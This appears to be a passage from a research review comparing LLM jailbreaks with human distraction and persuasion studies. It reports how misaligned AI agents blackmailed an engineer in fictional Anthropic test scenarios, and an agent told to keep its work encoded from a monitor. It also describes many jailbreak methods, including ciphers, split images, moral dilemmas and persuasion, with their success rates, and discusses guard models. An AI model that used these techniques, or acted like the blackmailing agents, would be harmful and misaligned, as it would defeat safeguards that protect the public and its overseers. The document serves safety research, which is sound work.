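Two other comparisons are evidence against load as the explanation. When the request was left whole among nine filler questions, only 9% to 22% of attacks succeeded, so filler helped much less than it did with a split request. When Chen, Xu and colleagues supplied the parts and the filler as text instead of images, the success rate fell to between 12% and 20%. Reading difficulty probably doesn't explain this drop, because low-resolution images worked no better than sharp ones. Safety training that covers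 text better than images would explain it.

Distraction may therefore make these attacks more effective, at least against smaller models and GPT-4o, but much of their success comes from splitting up the request and presenting it as images.

### Harm noticed and then overruled

A model can also consider at length whether to help and still reach the wrong answer. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that draws models into moral dilemmas in which giving harmful help seems to be the lesser evil. Once a model chooses that option, the attacker asks further questions to get details. The attack's success rate ranged from 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 87% for GLM-4-Plus.

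In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal signal was strong in the early layers, weak in the middle layers and present again at the end. Chua, Thai and colleagues conclude that the model detected harm and that its reasoning about the dilemma then overrode the detection. If so, the attack worked by getting the model to think about whether to comply and decide that it should, not by reducing its scrutiny.

The internal evidence is less clear than this conclusion implies. Harmful and harmless dilemmas overlapped along the refusal direction, so the early signal may have been a reaction to alarming language. Harm detectors trained on early layers also scored only 0.09 to 0.20 on other kinds of attack, while those trained on later layers scored 0.62 to 0.77. Chua, Thai and colleagues themselves suggest that the early-layer detectors had learned surface patterns.

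OpenAI's o1 models provide more direct evidence because users could read summaries of their reasoning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful past-tense attacks, the summaries mentioned possible harm, but the model often went on to treat the question as one about history and answer it. Some of those answers were too general to help an attacker much.

Asking two models to reason step by step did not consistently protect them from the dilemma attack, although extra reasoning should help if the attack works by interrupting scrutiny. The attack's success rate rose from 66% to 73% on Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 44% to 36% on a Mistral model.

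### Strong and weak justifications

Moral dilemmas work by argument, so they are closer to human persuasion than encoded requests are. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied persuasion more broadly in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They had a model rewrite harmful requests using each of 40 techniques from social science. Against GPT-3.5, logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harm, while threats were less effective.

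In a second experiment, the attacks succeeded against each of Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on at least 92% of 50 requests within ten trials. Each trial went through all 40 techniques, so a request could get up to 400 attempts. Two early Claude models complied with none of the requests in three trials. GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues think this may be because more capable models understand persuasion better.

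If an argument works because it is understood, load should make a good argument less effective, whereas it supposedly makes a bare harmful request more effective. In Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment, distraction made weak messages more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, because it inhibits people's dominant response to a message. Zeng and colleagues did not vary load, and none of the other jailbreak experiments described so far varied both load and the strength of the justification.

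Such an experiment could attach a weak justification, a strong one or none to the same plainly worded request, and add a separate task at several levels of difficulty. Let $p_J$ be how often the undistracted model complies given justification $J$, $d$ the share of its scrutiny that load prevents, and $b$ how often it complies when it doesn't scrutinise the request at all. As long as the model still understands the prompt, its compliance should be roughly

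$$P_J(d)=(1-d)\,p_J+d\,b.$$

Suppose the model complies 80% of the time with the strong justification and 10% with the weak one, and that $b$ is 65%. If load prevents half of the scrutiny, compliance falls to 72.5% with the strong justification and rises to 37.5% with the weak one, as the human results would suggest. But if $b$ is 90%, compliance rises with both justifications, to 85% and 50%. A model whose default is to comply might therefore never show the drop that Petty, Wells and Brock found with strong messages. The gap between the justifications halves from 70 points to 35 at either value of $b$, so it is the better measure.

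Researchers would need to check that the model could still restate both the request and the justification, because the gap would also shrink if the model lost track of the justification. They should also test arguments separately from endorsements. Distracted people rely more on cues such as a speaker's credibility, so distraction might weaken a logical appeal but leave an appeal to authority intact or even strengthen it.

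### Observations that would separate the explanations

Training a model to refuse encoded requests would be an especially informative test. If mismatched generalisation explains the jailbreaks, the model should again refuse requests in codes like those in the training data, as happened with past-tense requests. If distraction explains them, the training should do little unless it also makes the code easier for the model to read, which researchers could check with harmless encoded questions. However, practice might make the safety check itself less demanding, much as people need less attention for tasks they have practised. The benefit should then carry over to a new, equally difficult code, whereas a benefit from familiarity with the trained codes alone should not.

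The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. Real attacks often combine several of them.

| Observation | Distraction | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives | Disguise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success with two equally difficult codes, only one of which safety training covered | Equal | Higher for the code that training missed | Equal | Equal, if both hide the topic equally well |
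| Effect of refusal training on encoded requests, with no improvement in decoding | Small, unless the check becomes less demanding | Large for similar codes | Small | Large if the model learns to recognise the hidden topic |
| Refusals of a plain request as a separate task gets harder | Fall while the model still understands the request | Stay the same if the task is of a familiar kind | Fall only if the task's instructions favour an answer | Stay the same |
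| Success with equally complicated rules that favour either an answer or a refusal | Equal | Equal | Higher with rules that favour an answer | Equal |
| Harm signal just before a harmful answer | Weak or delayed, or present but unused | Weak, or present without a refusal | Present without a refusal | Weak or absent |
| Gap in compliance between strong and weak justifications as a separate task gets harder | Shrinks | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

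## Why heavy load makes jailbreaks fail, and how the peak moves with model ability

Distraction, unfamiliar input, competing instructions and disguise are all explanations of why refusals weaken. The fall in success under heavy load has at least two causes. A model may fail to follow the request, in which case it can't help with it. It can also read a difficult prompt correctly and agree to help, but give a worse answer than it would have given to a plain prompt.

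A model that fails to understand a request can still give a coherent answer, unlike the incoherent text that Huang and colleagues saw with their hardest codes. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested requests written in the wrong script, such as Arabic spelled with Latin letters and numerals. When a model misread a harmful word as a harmless phrase, it answered that phrase. At most 2% of answers contained specific harmful content.

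Very heavy load can also end in refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four small open models on prompts in two encodings that none of them could read, and the models refused nearly every prompt, harmful or harmless. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Claude 3 Haiku to guard a stronger model against coded requests. Attack success fell almost to zero, but the guard also blocked 96% of harmless requests. A rise in refusals at the hardest settings therefore doesn't show that the safety check has recovered. Establishing that requires testing harmless requests too.

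*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes how more sophisticated attacks draw harmful answers that stray from what the attacker asked for. Judges can miss this drift, so the measured fall in attack success may also come later than the real one.

### Measuring the loss on harmless questions

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. A published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

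They then tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where the model's willingness to answer would not affect the comparison. They sent jailbroken harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and gave GPT-4o harmless MMLU questions in jailbroken form. In both tests, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

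Part of that relationship may come from how Souly and colleagues measured refusals. They searched for stock refusal phrases, so an encoding that garbled a model's answers would make the model look more willing as well as less able. The loss of ability doesn't depend on this phrase search.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name and a definition. If $u_0$ is a model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and $u_J$ is its accuracy on the jailbroken questions that it does answer, then

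$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{u_0-u_J}{u_0}.$$

If an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the jailbreak tax is one third. The calculation excludes unanswered questions so that an attack's failure to get past refusals doesn't count as a loss of ability.

Weapon instructions are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions that are easy to grade. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse maths or biology questions, then used jailbreaks on them and graded the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusals.

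The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrote the prompt reduced maths accuracy by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of answered questions reduced it only a little. Telling the models to ignore the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so learning to refuse had not itself damaged them. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

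In the decomposition $A=c(1-s)q$, the tax roughly measures how far an attack lowers $cq$, the chance that the model both understands the prompt and answers it well. It doesn't show whether $c$ or $q$ has fallen.

### Stronger models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax at Anthropic on five Claude models. They used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had been attacking deployed safeguards. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the average relative loss across all five sets. (The averages for the four middle rows are calculated from the published accuracies.)

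| Model | GPQA, no jailbreak | GPQA, average under jailbreaks | Average loss, five question sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

The last two rows show the same model with and without long reasoning before it answers. On GPQA, the reasoning cut the loss from about 17% to 6%. With reasoning, the loss averaged 7.7% across the five sets. Most of that came from one set, about planning DNA cloning, where the loss was 25%. The other four sets averaged 3.5%.

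Multiple-choice scores understate how much the weaker models lost. A model that understood nothing would still get about 25% on GPQA by guessing. Counting only the score above 25%, Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its ability instead of 39%, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 8% instead of 6%. Some prompts also gave the answer choices in plain text, so a model could sometimes pick a likely answer without decoding the question. However, refusals counted as wrong answers, which could make the losses look larger than they were.

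Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend. Their largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, generally lost about as much performance as the one with 8 billion. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement, because the attacks that reduced performance most in their study used another model to rewrite the prompt, which may have removed information that no model could recover. A cipher keeps all the information, so a model that is better at decoding can recover more of it.

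Decoding seems to matter a great deal. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with success at the task (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

### What the loss depends on

Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 between added length and accuracy loss (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The relationship held among ciphers (0.59) and among other jailbreaks (0.72), so it doesn't merely reflect ciphers being longer and harder. But longer jailbreaks also tended to combine more tricks, so the correlation can't separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

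Zhu and colleagues measured how unusual each prompt was by how poorly Sonnet 4.5 could predict it, and found no clear relationship with the loss, with or without adjusting for length. This fits the idea that the falling side depends on how much work a prompt requires. It is much weaker evidence about the rising side, because a long run of rare symbols can become predictable as it repeats and still be unlike anything in safety training.

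The loss was also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA, where reasoning before answering raised accuracy by about 25 points, and 12.0% on a set of biology questions, where reasoning added one point. The pattern was strong in the three most capable models and absent in Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 had large losses on every question set, probably because it often failed at the decoding stage. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five question sets and they also differed in subject and length.

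Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complex jailbreak takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then compound, but they didn't test this. Compounding alone would lower accuracy more on questions that take more steps. If a jailbreak added a 2% chance of error to every step, a one-step question would lose 2% of its correct answers and a ten-step question would lose 18%. Misreading a single word of the question could have a similar effect.

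Writing in a cipher may harm a model's answers more than reading one. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Guo, Sleight and Roger in which models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason when they had to write their reasoning in it. Their answers got worse even though they could still understand the cipher.

A preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues on longer tasks supports this. They had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals work as a research agent on biology problems. At first it decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, which a monitor could easily have caught. The researchers then told it to keep its work encoded, but it only partly complied. Under nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, its score fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice sets. Load evidently lowers performance much less when the model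 can remove it by decoding once than when it lasts throughout the task.

### How the peak moves

If stronger models can follow harder inputs, the falling side of the curve should begin at a heavier load. How the peak changes also depends on the safety check. In an invented example, an older model recovers 100%, 90%, 40%, 5% and 0% of requests at five increasing loads, and its check stops 98%, 60%, 30%, 20% and 20% of those it recovers. A newer model can handle one more step of load, so it recovers 100%, 100%, 90%, 40% and 5%. The table gives $c(1-s)$ for the older model and for three versions of the newer one.

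| Load | Older model | Newer model, same check | Newer model, check also one step better | Newer model, check stops 98% at every load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Light | 36% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Moderate | 28% | 63% | 36% | 1.8% |
| Heavy | 4% | 32% | 28% | 0.8% |
| Extreme | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0.1% |

If a model's reading improves but its check doesn't, the peak in jailbreak success moves from light to moderate load and nearly doubles in height. If both improve by the same step, the peak stays the same height and the whole curve moves to heavier loads. The peak disappears only when the check works on everything the model can read.

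If tested only at light load, the last two versions would both score 2%, although one of them still has a weakness at moderate load.

The direct evidence that peaks move is limited. Huang and colleagues report that the more capable model in each family peaked at a higher MMLU score and a higher success rate. Since a stronger model scores higher on any code, a higher score at the peak doesn't show that the peak came at a harder code. Among the Claude models, the most effective code was of a harder type for the two stronger ones. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same best code, and on the larger set of 320 requests the attack succeeded less often against GPT-4o (59.1%) than against GPT-4o-mini (64.1%).

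Results with blurred images are similarly mixed. Song and colleagues found that the attack on Qwen3-VL worked best at 60 DPI for the 32-billion-parameter version and at 45 DPI for the 235-billion-parameter version. The attack on the larger model therefore peaked at a heavier load, as the argument predicts, but the peak was lower (67.4% against 86.2%).

Huang and colleagues predicted that codes too hard for any model in 2024 would work as attacks on later models. Zhu and colleagues found that later models can read harder ciphers, which supports part of this prediction. However, they measured accuracy on harmless questions and did not test whether each model would refuse a harmful one, so their results do not show whether these ciphers would work as attacks.

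Refusals don't necessarily improve as models become more capable. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that larger models were more vulnerable to some automatically optimised attacks, though less so in the GPT family, and concluded that safety training must grow with model size. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for attacks written by another model. Their success depended on the gap in ability between attacker and target, so a more capable target was harder for the same attacker to break.

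Better decoding can also help the check directly. *Recoverable but Unused* asked models to decode a request before answering it, and refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. In one small Gemma model they rose from 34% to 86%. Zhu and colleagues found that their strongest models most often gave their best answers when told to decode first. An attacker who uses this instruction to reduce the jailbreak tax may therefore make a refusal more likely.

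### Fixed disguises and persuasion in 2026

Base64 roughly shows how the effect of a fixed load changes as models become more able. In 2023 it mostly confused GPT-3.5 Turbo but often worked on the stronger GPT-4. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, it was one of the six fixed disguises that almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The load was too heavy for GPT-3.5 Turbo and near the peak for GPT-4, and it now seems to be light for the newer models.

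Opus 4.8 probably understood the requests in Base64 and refused them. Zhu and colleagues found that the more capable Claude models lost almost no accuracy with Base64, and Opus 4.8 is a later model than any they tested. However, developers have had years to train models against such a well-known encoding, so the same may not be true of an unfamiliar code that is harder to read.

Franco also tried one-shot persuasion, in which an attacking model gives the request a plausible justification or setting and sends it once, in ordinary language.

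| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One-shot persuasion, leaving out empty replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The first two rows count attempts differently, because each request went through all six disguises but only one round of persuasion. Even if every success with a disguise had involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only about 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, which is still less than persuasion. The six disguises also include role-play and an encyclopedia-style framing, which add little load, so their combined rate is only a rough measure of how well encoding works.

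For these models, a readable excuse worked better than a standard disguise. Zhu and colleagues also found that some strong attacks put almost no load on the model, so load is not necessary for a jailbreak.

Fable 5.1 came out after Fable 5 but was far easier to persuade, which suggests that a newer model's safety check isn't necessarily better. However, Franco replaced the attacking Qwen model with a newer one between the two tests. Since success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and target, a better attacker could explain some of the increase.

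Franco argues that the newer, stronger attacker can't account for the whole increase, because it should have helped about equally with every method. Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while the success rate of a method that revises its prompts in response to the target's answers rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. The argument is reasonable but not secure, because a persuasive prompt gets a single attempt with no feedback, so its success may depend more on how well the attacker writes. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco did not do this.

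The comparison also can't show whether Fable 5.1 became worse at refusing encoded requests, because Franco didn't test it with the fixed disguises. To find out whether the peak has moved or disappeared, researchers would have to test a recent model on newly invented codes of widely varying difficulty, and measure its refusals and its accuracy on harmless questions at each level.

### Lost reception in people and models

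In McGuire's terms, a model that can't decode a request has not received it. A model that receives the request and yields to it by agreeing to help must still carry it out, a step missing from the persuasion experiments because the students only had to report an opinion. As load increases, jailbreak success can therefore start to fall while the model still understands the request, and it should fall sooner for requests that take many steps of reasoning than for ones the model can answer from memory.

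Partial comprehension also has different consequences for people and models. The students in Petty, Wells and Brock's study could agree with a speaker while recalling only half of the arguments. A model that recovers only half of a technical request may get the subject right but give instructions that don't work, or it may answer a harmless question that the user didn't ask.

The human limit is also probably more stable. A distraction heavy enough to drown out a speech in 1964 would presumably still do so today, but a cipher that Haiku 4.5 can't read may give Opus 4.5 little trouble. A developer who relies on a model being unable to read an encoding would have to test this again with every new release.

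## What the comparison predicts for safety training built on deliberate reasoning

If load weakens refusals by using up a model's capacity, a safety check that takes a lot of thought should be easier to disrupt than one that takes little. Developers increasingly train models to reason about whether to answer a request, so the distraction hypothesis, if right, would have practical consequences. It leads to at least five predictions about such models. Researchers have some evidence on each, although few of the experiments varied load.

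### How deliberative alignment works

Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall written safety policies and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which summarises a paper by Melody Guan and colleagues, presents it as a remedy for two weaknesses of earlier safety training: models had to respond at once, without time to think through difficult cases, and they had to infer the rules from labelled examples instead of learning them directly.

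The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives safety-related prompts together with the text of the relevant policy. It writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which can also see the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI removes the policy text from these examples and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The model therefore learns to reason about a policy that is no longer in the prompt.
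4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts, and the scoring model, which still has the policy, rewards good answers.

Let $x$ be a prompt, $k$ the policy text, $z$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer. The examples come from

$$(z,y)\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid k,x),$$

and fine-tuning reduces

$$-\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x).$$

The policy $k$ appears in the first expression but not in the second, so the model can match the examples only by learning what the policy contains and when to refer to it.

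In OpenAI's main example, a user asks o1, in ROT13, for a payment method that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, considers the policy and concludes that it must refuse. It decoded the request before judging it, the same order that the transcribe-first prompt imposed on Qwen3-VL.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching it safety policies.

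OpenAI designed deliberative alignment to fix two weaknesses, each of which corresponds to an explanation of jailbreaks. A lack of time to think is close to overload, and having to infer rules from examples leads to mismatched generalisation. Because deliberative alignment addresses both at once, its success can't show which mattered more.

### Why models now rely more on judgement

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and added a subsection on using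 conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. The revised Model Spec keeps firm safety boundaries.

The practical change may be small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

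*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence for teaching a model reasons as well as correct behaviour. The experiments, done at Anthropic, concerned misbehaviour in fictional scenarios rather than jailbreaks. In these scenarios, Claude acts as an autonomous agent and can achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such scenarios.

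| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

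The advice data was the most efficient, because it matched the largest dataset of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It was also much less like the tests, which makes it more likely that the model learned something general. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

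"Reasoning" in these datasets means the explanation the assistant gives the user, and the examples contained no hidden chain of thought. The results therefore show that training on reasons changes what a model does, but they don't show that the model has to deliberate each time it acts.

Under the distraction hypothesis, load might do little harm if the training changed the model's immediate response, but it could interrupt a model that has to work through the reasons again every time. In one of the printed transcripts, the trained model goes through five options before it rejects blackmail, which looks more like deliberation. Repeating the tests with an additional task, or with the reasoning cut short, would help settle which is true.

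Kutasov and colleagues favour an explanation close to mismatched generalisation. Earlier safety training had consisted mostly of chat without tools, and they think that Claude fell back on what it had learned before safety training when it acted as an agent. In one test, giving the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude raised the rate of misbehaviour, even though a different name adds practically no load.

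### Undivided reasoning about a request should help

If the safety check fails because the model thinks too little about a request, more thought should strengthen the check, much as extra time may have helped Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how longer reasoning affected o1-preview and o1-mini under attack. They increased inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers, by asking for more reasoning, without training the models against the attacks or telling them what to expect.

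Many of the tests used maths problems, because it is easy to tell whether an attack on one has worked. The prompt contained a block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker used this block to try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For an attack of any fixed strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

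When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate sometimes rose and then fell as the model reasoned more. Zaremba and colleagues believe that a model with very little reasoning couldn't follow what the attacker wanted, that with more reasoning it could, and that with still more it ignored the attack.

This is an inverted U with the amount of reasoning on the horizontal axis instead of difficulty. It fits the formula $c(1-s)$ if comprehension recovers before scrutiny, as the distraction hypothesis requires. However, the task was arithmetic, and a model might need much less reasoning to recognise a request for a weapon than to recognise that an instruction about multiplication is false.

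Resistance to 35 published jailbreaks for harmful requests also rose almost steadily with the amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues then had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers tried each attack on the other four levels.

| Requested reasoning | Success of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
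| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, though the three middle levels hardly differed. The middle column may exaggerate the benefit. Levels 1 and 5 were tested on the same 60 attacks from the middle levels, but each was also tested on 20 that had beaten the other. Attacks that beat level 5, the most resistant setting, are probably stronger, so level 1 may have had the harder test.

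The other explanations also predict a benefit from more reasoning. A model that thinks for longer has more chance to work out what a disguised request is for, or to notice that a safety rule outranks the user's instructions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes an explanation based on generalisation, in which extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. It reports that longer reasoning added more protection to models that were already robust, and that model size didn't explain the difference.

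Varying the amount of reasoning could help tell the two accounts apart. If overload is the cause, extra reasoning should help most when load is heavy but the model can still recover the request, because that is when the safety check most lacks capacity. If familiarity matters instead, extra reasoning should help least with a difficult code that safety training never covered. A developer could test several levels of load with several amounts of reasoning, and ask the model to restate the request at each combination. Without the restatements, more reasoning might appear to make a model less safe only because it enabled the model to read the request.

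### Reasoning about something else should not help

A model can reason at length while devoting little of that reasoning to whether it should answer the request. Suppose it writes $T$ tokens of reasoning, and a share $f$ of them address that question. A model that writes 1,000 tokens with $f = 20\%$ uses 200 tokens on the question, while one that writes 5,000 tokens with $f = 2\%$ uses only 100. If distraction explains jailbreaks, refusals should depend on something like $fT$, and $T$ alone should predict them poorly.

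Zaremba and colleagues found that at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case. This fits the prediction. They call it "nerd sniping" and think the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker also sometimes arrived at the tactic of keeping a model busy with irrelevant work. But the experiment didn't control which cases got unusually long reasoning. A confusing attack could both prolong the reasoning and succeed for some other reason, so the correlation is only suggestive.

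They found another exception that has little to do with distraction. When an attacking model could rewrite harmful requests freely, more reasoning gave little protection. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent. The rewritten request was often for information with both harmless and harmful uses, so answering it might not break any policy. Longer reasoning can't settle a question that the policy leaves open, even for a model with unlimited capacity.

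Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the budget or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35% with the smallest. It also kept a secret from attackers about 80% of the time, up from 60%.

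Refusals of harmful requests barely changed with longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because harmful requests are often ambiguous. They note that in the tests with planted instructions, the prompt gave the model a clear rule to apply as it reasoned for longer.

The null result fits poorly with the idea that thinking about a request makes refusal more likely. It fits better with overload, because most of these requests were easy to read and came with no second task, so the safety check may already have had all the capacity it could use. Ri and colleagues likewise found that forcing models to reason for longer did not change ordinary refusals. A test using requests that are hard to read or come with a second task would be more informative.

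Reasoning can also create a risk of its own if users can see it. Wu and colleagues counted a harmful request as a failure if the reasoning contained unsafe material, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, safety fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. They explain this with a simple bound. If each token carries a risk of at least $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that $L$ tokens reveal something is at least

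$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token carried an independent 0.01% risk of failure, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A model that deliberates carefully and then refuses might still reveal harmful details in its reasoning.

A second task can draw a reasoning model away from its main one. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant problems in prompts, with an instruction to prioritize those problems. The table shows results on a revised version of MMLU.

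| Planted text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.0% | 89.2% | 941 |
| Simple arithmetic | 89.9% | under 1% | 1,649 |
| Competition maths | 88.2% | under 1% | 4,928 |
| Misleading instructions without a problem to solve | 88.9% | under 1% | 542 |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote five times as much when the distractor was a competition problem, and got almost everything wrong. This confirms that more reasoning is no protection if the model spends it on the wrong task. But the difficulty of the distractor hardly mattered. Simple arithmetic did as much damage as competition maths, and so did misleading instructions with no problem attached. The model seems to have failed because it followed the wrong instruction, which is an example of competing objectives. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse of an overload effect on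 a maths benchmark, where arithmetic distractors lowered its accuracy to 74.4% and competition problems only to 95.7%.)

That experiment measured accuracy, not refusals. In *Distractor-Based Jailbreaking Attacks in Language Models*, Rowney and Ying (2026) tested harmful requests by hiding each one among fictional settings, redundant remarks and instructions to focus on some abstract aspect of the request. Across about 5,000 prompts, a small DeepSeek-R1 model gave harmful answers in about 7.5% of trials and Ministral-8B in 13.4%.

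When the attack on the DeepSeek model succeeded, the word "ethical" still appeared in the reasoning at a normalised rate of 3.1 per response, compared with 0.09 for harmless requests. Rowney and Ying conclude that the models kept part of their ability to recognise harmful requests. If so, the model would have noticed a problem but failed to act on it. The same apparently happened to Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers, who could still tell good arguments from bad ones.

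The comparison can't show whether the distractors reduced scrutiny, because it doesn't include harmful requests without distractors. A model might have written "ethical" ten times in its reasoning about those requests. Some distractors also placed the request in an ethical discussion, which alone could have brought such words into the reasoning.

It remains unclear from the long puzzles used in refusal dilution, and from the effort settings that made no clear difference to that attack, whether refusals depend on the total amount of reasoning or on how much of it concerns the request. A decisive test would hold the total length of reasoning constant and vary the share that concerned the request. The distraction explanation predicts that refusals would rise with that share. Mismatched generalisation predicts little effect if the irrelevant reasoning is of a familiar kind, and competing objectives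 predicts an effect only if the other task's instructions favour an answer. Developers who report a reasoning budget as a safety measure should therefore also report how much of the reasoning addressed the safety question.

### A check made separately from the task should survive load

Someone who only has to spot a suspicious speaker can ignore the rest of the speech. A guard model similarly checks a conversation without having to answer the user. If answering uses up the capacity needed for checking, a guard should keep working when the main model's own check fails.

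Huang and colleagues tested three guards, including the Sonnet and Haiku guards, against coded requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each guard checked both the user's input and the model's output. The researchers also sent 100 clearly harmless requests in the same code.

| Guard model | Effect on attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | down almost to zero | 96% |
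| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | down 10 points | 0% |

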